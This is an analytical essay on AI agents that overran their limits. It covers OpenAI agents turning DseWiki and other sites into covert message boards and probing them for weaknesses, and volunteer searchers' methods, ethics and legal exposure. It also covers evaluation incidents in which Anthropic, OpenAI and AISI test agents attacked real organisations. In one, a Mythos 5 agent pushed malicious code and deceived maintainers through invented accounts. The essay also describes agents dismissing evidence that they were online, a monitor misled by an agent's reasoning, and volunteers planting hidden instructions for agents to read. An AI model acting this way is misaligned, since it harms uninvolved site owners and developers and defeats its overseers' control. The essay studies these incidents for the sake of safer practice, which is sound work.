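But being able to edit a page does not give someone permission to use the site for something else. Suppose the retired bus driver's wiki has an "edit" button on every page and a line inviting everyone to help. He wants corrections to timetables and perhaps photographs of old buses. If a walking club starts using his pages to arrange its Sunday hikes, its members know they are not doing what he invited people to do, even if he has written no rule against it. The agents on DseWiki were in the club's position.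 According to Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*, they edited to communicate with one another and not to improve the wiki.

A site's owner may state in written terms what the site is for, and an operator should read those first. The site's contents and the behaviour of the people who run it also show what they allow. DseWiki's full name, Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki, describes its subject, and its 2,640 pages had kept to that subject for 25 years. From 2 June, a moderator was also deleting the agents' pages. Even if an agent might have assumed in May that its messages were welcome, by the middle of June it could see that someone at the site did not want them. The agents understood this well enough to make backup copies, which was a way of working around the moderator's refusal.

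Leitner later told the Austrian radio station Ö1 that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had used several of his "open wiki systems", so he did regard them as open. On 4 September he wrote in a notice on the start page that DseWiki had been the target of heavy activity by AI agents, and that anyone who wants to edit it now needs a password from him. Wiener Zeitung's *Angriff auf österreichische Website* also quotes part of the notice. The notice can't prove what he would have allowed in May, but it does show that the agents' use of the site made it harder for everyone else to edit, since any programmer who wants to correct a page now has to write to Leitner first.

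Wikipedia is a harder case for the third rule, because it invites anyone to edit and has far more people to check the results. But an organisation that welcomes edits from anyone can still object to being used in somebody's test, and the English-language Wikipedia requires people to get approval before they run automated editing programs. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) observes in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the foundation, which had to deal with the consequences, discovered and reported the activity, and OpenAI did not.

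If the agents had written accurate articles about programming, the edits would have matched DseWiki's purpose, and Leitner might have been delighted. But he or a moderator would still have had to check them, and 13,000 careful articles take far longer to check than 13,000 lists of links. The researcher would also have been using the site to test her agents, which is different from contributing to it. She can find out whether the owner minds with one email before the experiment. If he does not answer, she can set up her own wiki.

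### Hacking, spam or misalignment

OpenAI called the "wiki incident" misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to do what people intended. It objected to the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki*, and said it had not been able to review the researchers' report before publication. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London, however, considers the attempts to alter the site a cyberattack, according to Yeni Akit's *OpenAI ajanlarının Alman internet sitesinde 15 bin düzenleme yaptığı iddiası*.

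Five days after its first article, Reuters reviewed similar activity on more than 20 further sites. *OpenAIs Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Reuters described the behaviour as not hacking and in some ways "closer to spam". This seems fair for most of the messages on DseWiki. The agents had got around one of OpenAI's restrictions, but anyone could edit the wiki, so they did not have to break into it to post a list of links.

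The word "spam" fits the rest of what they did less well. Agents copied an administrator's username, which spammers do not usually do, and searched the site for weaknesses to exploit. How far they got is uncertain. Ars Technica describes posts that shared possible methods of attack, while krone.at writes that agents tried to hack the site. Posts sharing a method are not evidence that anyone used it, so Olejnik's description may be right for some of the agents' activity and too strong for most of it.

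The choice of word matters in practice because companies have established procedures for reporting a break-in but few for reporting unwanted text. OpenAI has announced new guidelines for disclosing incidents that fall short of a conventional cyberattack. The choice also matters during an experiment. An operator who asks only whether her agents have hacked anything could truthfully answer "no" about thousands of the pages on DseWiki and let the run continue. She would do better to ask whether they have left anything on a system whose owner did not agree to it. The first list of links on 24 May would then have been enough reason to stop the run.

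## Searching other people's sites for agent messages

The public learned about the messages on DseWiki because four outsiders went looking for traces of agents after the attack on Hugging Face. According to their account, which Willison quotes, they began by asking the Chinese model Kimi K3 what kinds of software an agent with read-only permission might still manage to write to. Its answer included early wikis. They then used a script to ask for examples of each kind, and the second wiki program on Kimi's list was UseModWiki, which DseWiki appears to use. The researchers call this step "probing", by which they seem to mean questioning the model further, not trying edits on anyone's site.

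This was a clever way to start, since the agents had presumably drawn on similar knowledge when they chose their sites, and it put no burden on site owners. Most of the evidence was then public. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* explains that DseWiki keeps every edit of more than 64 characters, even if a moderator deletes the page.

Within hours of their report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, was sharing sites it had missed. He had given the published data to his own agent and told it to look for the same traces, such as the odd names agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord. Axios reports that by the following week the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds consisted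 of a handful of posts. Nobody had independently confirmed much of this activity, and the volunteers had not connected most of the new sites to any company.

Other people who searched reported different totals. Satter and Seetharaman compared the findings of six individuals or groups in the Reuters article *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Andrew Yoon of the Californian nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new sites, the DseWiki researchers counted 23, and the software developer Kenneth DeGraff found at least 10. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than ten.

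Most of them looked for text from DseWiki that also appeared elsewhere at about the same time, for similar usernames, or for the same obscure questions. Some of these matches are much stronger evidence than others. Agents on the chemistry wiki had written a single address from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's site ten times in different forms, according to Inc. Russia, which a chemistry student is unlikely to do. An interest in Iowa's cancer statistics proves little by itself. Since 4 September, anybody has been able to copy the agents' names and phrases from the published data, so a match in a later post could be a joke or come from another volunteer's agent.

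### What the searchers allowed themselves

The searchers don't seem to have agreed on common rules, but several took precautions that others could adopt. The DseWiki researchers redacted personal information and left the wiki's human visitors out of their data, except for moderators deleting agents' pages. They also published their own copy of the messages so that curious readers wouldn't need to visit the original site. The copy appears to block requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers, which makes it harder for new agents to pick up the old advice in it.

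DeGraff found that agents had used a link-shortening service at Vanderbilt University to store data, and that its public statistics page showed more than 200 requests to an FBI database of crime figures. Some of the requests contained what looked like somebody's real access key rather than the public test key. DeGraff did not try the key or publish it, but reported it to the FBI and the university. The stakes were fairly low, since the database exists to publish crime statistics, and researchers quoted in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) point out that almost anyone could get such a key. But DeGraff could not be sure what else the key opened without using it, and its owner had not given him permission to do that.

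It is less clear what the searchers told site owners before naming their sites, or whether Wiedermann-Möller told his agent not to edit anything. Owners can also be hard to identify. Leitner told Reuters that he provides DseWiki's hosting and software, and that its operator had spent hours cleaning up. The moderator was therefore probably someone other than Leitner, and a searcher who wanted permission to test the wiki would have had two people to ask. Reuters could not reach the operator.

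### From reading a page to running agents

People who look for agent messages can do six quite different things, all of which they might call "searching".

| Action | Burden on the owner | Damage to evidence | Legal exposure | What the searcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | One log entry | None, unless the site publishes its visits | Very low | Whether the page contains messages now |
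| Reading public logs | A few larger downloads | Usually none | Low for access, but privacy law may cover the IP addresses | Who wrote what and when, often including deleted pages |
| Crawling a site in volume | Slower pages and perhaps a higher bill | The crawler's visits bury the agents' visits in the server logs | Low to moderate, since it may break the site's terms | How far the activity spread |
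| Scanning many sites for writable ones | Small for each owner, but there are many owners | The requests may look like the agents' own | Moderate, depending on the country and the request | Which sites agents could have used |
| Probing one site with a test edit | Somebody has to notice the edit and remove it | A new entry among those under investigation | Considerable without permission | Whether the site accepts edits |
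| Running one's own agents there | As much as the original agents caused | Nobody can easily separate the two sets of messages | Highest | How the searcher's agents behave there |

Reading logs is the most useful of these methods for finding out where agents have been. A test edit imposes more on the site and shows only that it would accept a message today. Running agents on the site reveals even less about what other agents did there in May. A researcher who wants to know how agents behave on an old wiki can install the same software on her own server and watch them there.

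People most easily underestimate the load they put on a site when they crawl it. In June 2026 the DseWiki researchers counted 380,901 requests from ChatGPT's page-fetching tool, or about one every seven seconds. A volunteer's program that fetches ten pages a second would make as many requests in under eleven hours. If fifty volunteers all do this on the day a story breaks, they may cause a hobby site more trouble than the agents did. One person should copy the site slowly and share the copy with the others.

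Even reading agents' messages can involve bystanders. In October, Swarmchasers investigated a separate group of agents that were collecting data from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. The agents had sent results to inboxes that outsiders could read. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that the volunteers examined 16 of these inboxes and traced 15 to the cloud service of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. The other came from Iraq and seemed to belong to a person who had nothing to do with the investigation and may not have known that strangers could read the inbox. The volunteers could not have known this before they looked, but they could delete whatever they had saved from it.

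### What the law allows

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court concluded that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably does not break the Act. LinkedIn later won because hiQ had broken its user agreement, so people who crawl a site against its terms can still be sued.

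Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm in how they do it, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. A volunteer who only reads public logs hardly needs this protection. A volunteer who makes a test edit might want it, but she would have to argue that she was testing a security flaw, even though wikis are meant to accept edits. The policy also doesn't stop a site's owner from suing her, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries.

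In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a safe harbour for AI testing. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action against people who test their AI systems in good faith. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), it applies only to systems that the organisation owns or controls. A company that adopts it can therefore invite people to test its agents, but not on a stranger's wiki.

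Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter in one respect, because a person can commit its basic offence without getting past a password. They only have to make a computer do something in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who had donated to a tsunami appeal, begun to suspect that the site was fake, and tested its security. He stole and damaged nothing. *DPP v Lennon* (2006) concerned a teenager who had bombarded his former employer with emails. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server implicitly agrees to receive emails, but not a flood of them intended to disrupt it. A court could similarly reason that the owner of an open wiki agrees to corrections, but not to every edit the site allows. Ministers said in late 2025 that they were considering a defence for security researchers.

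Section 202a of the German criminal code makes it a crime to gain access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection, so it does not cover reading an open page. It can cover using a password that somebody else left exposed. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 after he used a password stored in a company's software to open its database, where he found exposed customer data and reported it. So DeGraff's decision not to try the key was prudent as well as considerate. Section 303a, which covers altering other people's data without permission, is more relevant to someone who changes a page. The justice ministry published a draft exemption for security research in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it.

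Austrian law may apply to DseWiki because its server is in Graz. An agent told to check a thousand wikis will not look up where each one is hosted. A searcher who plans to do more than read should first get legal advice that covers other countries as well as her own.

### What network researchers already accept

Researchers who measure the internet have argued for years about contacting machines whose owners they can't ask for permission. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the ethics of medical and behavioural research to computing. It has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence (weighing likely harms against benefits and reducing the harms), justice in who bears the burdens, and respect for law and the public interest. One of its important ideas is that a study of computers can hurt people whom the researcher never meets. Someone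 studying agent messages, for example, still has to count the bus driver's lost evenings as a harm, even though the study isn't about him.

The following year Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, in *ZMap*, presented a program that could contact nearly every public address on the older, still dominant version of the internet in under 45 minutes. Nobody can ask billions of addresses for consent. The paper instead recommends that researchers:

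- coordinate with their own network's administrators and check that the traffic will not overwhelm anyone;
- use the scanning machines' names and web pages to explain who is scanning and why;
- offer a simple way to opt out, and act on requests promptly;
- scan no more widely or often than the research requires, and spread the traffic out.

It adds that researchers should not exploit flaws or enter protected systems. After about 200 scans, 145 recipients had written to the team, which excluded 91 of them from later scans. Under these norms, a brief, harmless request is acceptable if the sender is easy to identify and stops when asked.

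The Internet Census of 2012 scanned the internet from about 420,000 devices without their owners' consent. Its anonymous author had taken over the devices, mostly home routers and similar equipment, which had no password or an obvious one. The author claimed to have been careful. The program ran at low priority, disappeared when the device restarted, and included a file with a contact address, but few owners of a home router would ever find that file.

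The census was also worse science than its size suggested. In *An Internet Census Taken by an Illegal Botnet* (2014), Krenc, Hohlfeld and Feldmann concluded that the data was genuine but the measurements had methodological flaws, and that they could not verify several of the author's claims. They noted that legitimate studies had already run censuses as large or larger. Other researchers could do this with their own devices, so the author had no need to use 420,000 that belonged to strangers.

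### Why a search for writable sites needs a stricter rule

A ZMap-style scan tests whether a machine responds, so a response is conclusive. A searcher can often guess whether a wiki accepts edits from strangers by looking at the wiki software named on the page, but some owners have changed their settings. To be certain, she has to make an edit, which means writing to a third party's site, as she was supposed to avoid doing.

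Security researchers can sometimes design a harmless test. In 2014, when a flaw called Heartbleed affected much of the web's encryption software, Durumeric and colleagues found vulnerable servers with a request that revealed the flaw without extracting any data. An equivalent for wikis is hard to imagine, because even a test edit deleted a second later may stay in the page history and may trigger an email to everyone who watches the page.

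An opt-out also protects only people who notice the scan. The network administrators who wrote to the ZMap team were reading their logs, but none of the owners of the obscure sites that Reuters asked about returned its messages. Owners who don't answer a reporter asking about their own site will not respond to an opt-out notice in a server log either. Researchers therefore need the owner's consent before doing anything that changes a site.

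Agents make this worse because they can try thousands of sites before anybody checks the first result. An agent told to find out where other agents could post may also conclude that the best way to find out is to post. A searcher who permits her agent only to read, and trusts it to comply, is relying on the same arrangement that failed on DseWiki.

A volunteer's agent can also contaminate the evidence. Vanderbilt's statistics page recorded details of every visit, and agents had requested a single campus news address there tens of thousands of times. If the volunteer's agent visits such a page while searching for the original agents' names and phrases, these may end up in the public log, where the next volunteer could find them and report a new sighting.

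Agents can also use a published list of sites that accept their messages. Swarmchasers published a first account of the agents on Amap on 4 October, while those agents were still running. Soon afterwards one of them used "fleet", a term the group had coined, and the volunteers concluded that agents had read their report (NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't*). Agents would probably read a public directory of writable wikis too. Searchers should give owners time to close their sites before publishing such a list, or publish only the number of sites.

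### Where the strict rule goes too far

Visiting forty old wikis to look for agents' messages is also scanning. A complete ban on scanning would therefore forbid a volunteer from spending an evening this way, even though any visitor may view those wikis. Under such a ban, most of the sites found in September would have stayed unknown.

Banning searches without permission would also be bad for some owners. If agents fill a part of the bus driver's wiki that he never looks at, the only person likely to tell him is someone who looked without asking. There is good evidence that such warnings help. When Durumeric and colleagues told some server operators that their servers were vulnerable to Heartbleed, 39.5% fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of operators they had not yet told.

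The rules should allow a searcher to read other people's sites but not to write to them without permission. She may read public pages on many sites if she goes slowly, identifies herself and stops when asked, as the ZMap practices require. She should use search engines and web archives where possible, since they have already collected the pages. Unless the owner has agreed, she may not make a test edit, try a key, or send a request meant to change something. Some old sites change when a link is visited, so she should not follow a link if she cannot tell what it does.

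### The case for the searchers

Defenders of the searches can point out that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks without disclosing it. On the day the story broke, a spokesperson would not say whether the agents were OpenAI's, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that they were, but acknowledged only DseWiki, while volunteers were finding more than ten other sites. Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said on 9 September that OpenAI had still not contacted him.

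The pressure also worked on Tencent. Two days after Swarmchasers published its full report on Amap, Tencent said that agents it used to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* describes this as apparently the first such acknowledgement by a major Chinese company. A volunteer could reasonably say that this result justifies a few unwanted requests to a dormant website, and that people who insist that searchers behave perfectly are helping the companies keep quiet.

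This is a strong argument for searching but a much weaker one for probing, because the searchers got nearly all of these results by reading. The DseWiki researchers used a public edit history, and DeGraff compared published edits with other public pages. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined the public records of a service that opens suspicious links for its users. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. These records moved the earliest known activity back by at least two months, to 6 March, and showed three attempts to hack public data providers. The researchers linked at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents.

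Searching can also be fast. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours investigating activity that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations, using only public data. They found that agents had reached staging environments, the test versions of sites that developers use before publishing changes. They also found signs of agents probing the sites of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group.

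But they could not rule out that agents had reached sensitive data, because some of the records were gone or inaccessible. This is a limit of passive reading, but a test edit would not bring back a deleted record either. The site owners' private logs or OpenAI's own transcripts might settle the question, but somebody has to ask for them. A site owner will probably be less willing to share his logs with a searcher who has tried edits on his site without permission.

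### Pages that give instructions to the searcher's agent

Agents sometimes follow instructions they find on a web page, even if the page's author has no authority over them. Swarmchasers relied on this in October. After noticing that agents had read its report, the group added text to the page, hidden from human visitors. The text described a service that agents could send questions to, and asked them which model they were, what their task was and who operated them. Ten emails in Mandarin had arrived by the next morning, and Fat Tail Daily's *Rogue AI’s Day at the Zoo* (2026) puts the total at 33.

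The volunteers wrote only on their own page, not on a third party's. But they interfered with Tencent's evaluation by answering the agents' questions. One agent thanked them after checking their answers for six locations against its own. The hidden text also contained false claims. According to TechRadar's *Thanks again for your help!*, it suggested that the service had already helped other agents retrieve information. The group later conceded that misleading the agents "was not a good idea".

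The volunteers learned fairly little from the deception. Several agents said they were Claude, Anthropic's model, but the volunteers concluded from the agents' writing that this was unlikely. They found the link to Tencent mostly by reading records. They could have avoided the deception by posting an honest notice asking the agents' operator to get in touch, though the operator might not have replied.

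A volunteer who sends her own agent to read such pages exposes it to the same technique, even if nobody wrote the messages as a trap. If her agent reads a request for a missing table of wages and finds the table, it may post it to help. Her agent is then taking part in the activity she set out to investigate, and other volunteers may count its message as another find.

Telling the agent to ignore instructions in the pages reduces this risk but does not remove it. Having an ordinary program download the pages is safer, because it won't follow instructions written in them. The program should download slowly, from a list that a person has checked. The agent then reads only the saved copies, in a sandbox with no outbound network access. It can still reach wrong conclusions, for example by accepting a message's claim that a site is harmless, so a person has to check each match against the original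 text before naming the site.

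## Security tests that reached real systems, by mistake and by design

A sandbox protects outsiders only if its outbound access is actually blocked. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its own security tests had been as isolated as it believed, and found that its models had attacked three real organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret information, the "flag", on a machine in a made-up company's network, and the agent has to break in and find it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which had reached real systems. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests models for their developers, had built the environments.

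In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security firm. The agent then used the firm's credentials to gain further access. In the last run, an internal research model couldn't reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one.

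Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything.

In an alignment assessment published after the summer, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, and nobody at Anthropic knew for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to security, and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner.

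### How a closed test came to be open

Anthropic told the agents in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines in Irregular's environment were connected to it. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection.

This could easily happen to a smaller project. Suppose the researcher with the twenty agents hires a firm to run them. The firm's brochure describes a closed environment, so she writes "you are offline" in the prompt. But last month an engineer at the firm switched the connection on for a customer whose agents had to download software, and never switched it off. The researcher trusts the firm, and the firm assumes she would have said something if the connection mattered. Nobody has tried to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, and the only written statement that the agents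 are offline is her own prompt, which she based on the brochure.

Watching a few trial runs would probably not have revealed the mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that agents attacked real systems in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, 100 trial runs would have a 99% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰) of including no such attack. A single attempt to connect out of the sandbox would have succeeded, exposing the error in seconds.

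Agents are also difficult to monitor in a hacking test because they are supposed to attack things. Irregular says that existing tools flag most of the legitimate attacks as well. But in a test that is meant to be offline, any outgoing connection means that something is wrong, so staff don't have to judge whether it looks malicious.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, one missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. A record of network traffic doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning or statements.

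### What the agents made of it

The false statement in the prompt also gave the agents a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic thought this was most of the explanation. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and thought the models' belief that they were in a simulation was arguably reasonable.

The later assessment withdrew much of that. Anthropic now says that it relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and that the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet. Its staff restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and changed what they saw:

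- Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the signs of a real system became clearer, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was a permitted target. When staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, once it realised that its target was real. It continued in most of the restarted runs, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

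None of the four prompts stated which systems were in scope. A clear list of permitted targets might have prevented Opus 4.7's attack on the company. There is less reason to expect that a list would have stopped Mythos 5, which continued despite much plainer signs. An operator should write an accurate prompt because doing so takes little effort and sometimes works, but it cannot replace switching off the connection.

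### One scenario and several developers

Irregular says all the disclosures by its customers concern the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single scenario in which the agent helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get sensitive data. Irregular's engineers invented a name for the company. They normally check that such a name is not in use, but the real domain was little known and they missed it. The instructions gave the agents the addresses of the simulated target, and the vast majority stayed inside the simulation, but a handful targeted the real domain instead. One agent strayed to another site with a similar name, where it obtained publicly posted credentials.

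The mistake affected several developers because Irregular gave them the same test. Semafor reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all got online and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. OpenAI's account, which Willison (2026) quotes, also describes a model that exploited a real website because the fictional target's name matched the site's domain. CyberScoop lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) also connects Meta's disclosure to Irregular's environments.

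Google's case is less clear. Tom's Guide includes Google among the companies that have acknowledged unauthorised access by their models, but Irregular does not name its customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* repeats the site's earlier summary of the affair, "three breaches, three labs, one vendor", which seems to exclude a fourth developer.

Irregular's explanation that everything came from one scenario doesn't fit Anthropic's account. Anthropic says each of the three incidents it reported in July involved a different fictional scenario, and a name clash had nothing to do with the malicious package. The two companies may be counting different things, since Irregular focuses on the incident that several customers shared. Choosing another name would fix the problem only if the name was the whole cause. If the connection was open in several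 scenarios, a better name would have protected one company but left other systems on the internet reachable.

Even a careful check of domain names can go out of date, because somebody can register a name the following week. Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run. Internet standards reserve a few domain endings, such as ".test", that nobody can register for a public site. A test address with one of these endings cannot belong to a real company, although an agent may notice that it looks artificial.

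Irregular disabled the scenario, reviewed its logs, expanded its manual review of what agents do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also intends to document each test's set-up with its customers, so that both sides agree on what is connected. According to Semafor, it has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. That change would have prevented all of these intrusions, but Irregular still maintains that some realistic tests need live access.

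### Who is responsible when three bodies share a test

Anthropic writes that many factors contributed to the incidents, but that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is a decent attitude after an accident and avoids a public quarrel with a supplier, but it is less helpful to other companies that work together, which need to know beforehand which of them has to check the connection.

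The Next Web describes a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. It is right about where the connection was left open, but it understates the developers' responsibility. Anthropic had removed the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, and it later said the models behaved badly once they were online.

It makes sense to divide responsibility according to what each body controls. The developer decides whether to hand over a model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic says this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained, so the developer should see evidence of containment first. The evaluator controls the network and the scenario, so it can produce that evidence. The host, which may be a cloud company, can cut off the machines, but it cannot know that a test is supposed to be offline unless someone tells it. All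 three also need the name of one person who can stop the run without waiting for others to agree.

Deadlines make it harder for evaluators to read transcripts properly. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on a model before its release. A developer who sets such a deadline may not leave the evaluator enough time to both run the simulations and read the transcripts with care.

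An evaluator with several customers also has a duty to warn the others when one reports a faulty test, because the customers can't do this themselves. Anthropic knew on 24 July that a test had gone wrong, but only Irregular, the evaluator, presumably knew who else had bought it. Irregular messaged OpenAI two days after Anthropic messaged Irregular. That is fairly quick for a company in the middle of an emergency, but a contract could require the evaluator to suspend a faulty test for every customer as soon as one of them reports it.

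### AISI left the connection on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, deliberately gave its agents open internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with an older one. It wanted the agents to be able to download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. The developers allow this because they trust AISI to test the limits of what their models can do.

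Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI says that the overwhelming majority of runs went as intended, which is true of the seven models taken together, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst run, an agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a public project that it seems to have wrongly connected with its task. It proposed a change containing malicious code. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and wrote to them under invented names. It also used a second account to claim that an independent reviewer had found nothing wrong with the code.

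AISI reports that a human maintainer caught and rejected the code. The press gives much of the credit to a bystander, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Demir warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent then tried to discredit him from its second account. Lukasz Olejnik, who had called the edits to DseWiki a cyberattack, told Reuters that this "crossed the line from autonomous hacking to interactive deception" (republished by Carrier Management, 2026).

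AISI says its investigation found no resulting real-world harm. Most importantly, the malicious code never became part of the project. But a diagram in AISI's technical report, described by Willison, shows that the agent briefly had access to a sandbox where a suspicious outsider was testing the code. If that person had opened the code on an ordinary laptop, the result could have been much worse. A student who tried to help a stranger's project also ended up in an argument with two accounts that belonged to the same machine. Neither he nor the maintainers had agreed to any of this.

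One agent also left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse the accounts it had made, and later agents followed the instructions. AISI had been assessing these agents independently, just as OpenAI had intended to keep its runs apart, but the agents could communicate through GitHub because they could all write to it. Since GitHub is a third party, AISI needed its help to remove what the agents had left there.

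### Three days to notice and an hour to stop

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring raised an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious change on GitHub. They stopped all related evaluations and blocked internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, every run had ended and the affected machines were isolated.

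This is a good example of the fourth rule in practice. AISI's staff apparently had both the means and the authority to stop everything before they understood what had happened. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had taken five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping its runs.

But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, since AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. The agent triggered it by choosing an unusually conspicuous way to hide its traffic. An agent sending the same messages over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

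AISI notified GitHub before publishing its account on 4 August. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms, and it worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left and to notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties and has been investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI.

AISI has since stopped granting evaluations internet access by default, and staff must now justify it. AISI is also adding finer controls on where agents can connect and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It will also check that each task can be solved within its limits. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. An audit of past evaluations covers nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

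AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the technology was available. It had judged open access acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. An approval for live access should therefore name the model it covers and expire when a stronger one becomes available.

### The sandbox protected the wrong people

EDRM warns against confusing an agent that acts out of scope with one that escapes its sandbox. AISI's agents neither escaped nor tried to, and Anthropic found no deliberate escape. In this respect, both cases differed from the attack on Hugging Face.

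The sandboxes worked as designed, but they were designed mainly to protect the organisations that built them. AISI's kept agents away from the rest of its infrastructure, and Anthropic's evaluations ran on machines with no access to its sensitive systems or its customers' data. No equivalent barrier protected a student in Texas from the agents. Irregular says that most security systems protect an organisation from attackers, and that few tools protect outsiders from an attacker within it. The second rule exists to protect those outsiders, so a test with unrestricted outbound network access breaks it even if the sandbox holds.

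### Whether the agents broke any rules

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded from AISI's published prompt that the models found loopholes in the rules, like a genie that grants a wish too literally. AISI concedes part of this. It had not told the agents to leave the open internet alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

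Schneier is right that the prompt left a lot unsaid, but every prompt does. A company that hires a human to test its security doesn't write down that he may not invent a colleague and use her to pressure a student. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. This suggests it saw that someone could object, although AISI remains unsure how much the agent understood.

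The dispute about loopholes also concerns only what AISI had allowed. If the prompt had said, "You may deceive anyone you like," the agent would have been following its instructions, but the maintainers would have been in the same position. AISI has authority over its own ranges, but it could not give permission on behalf of GitHub users.

### The case for live access

Willison was surprised that AISI had put no network restrictions on agents whose filters were off, and thought it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. Still, AISI and Irregular had serious reasons for wanting a live connection. Criminals use the internet, and a model tested without it may fail at something it could have done with a search engine and a downloaded tool. The developer may then release the model with weak safeguards, which could harm many more strangers than any test would.

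*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) observes that success in a test proves the model has at least that ability, but that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. Failure in a closed test range is even weaker evidence, because the range may have lacked something the agent needed.

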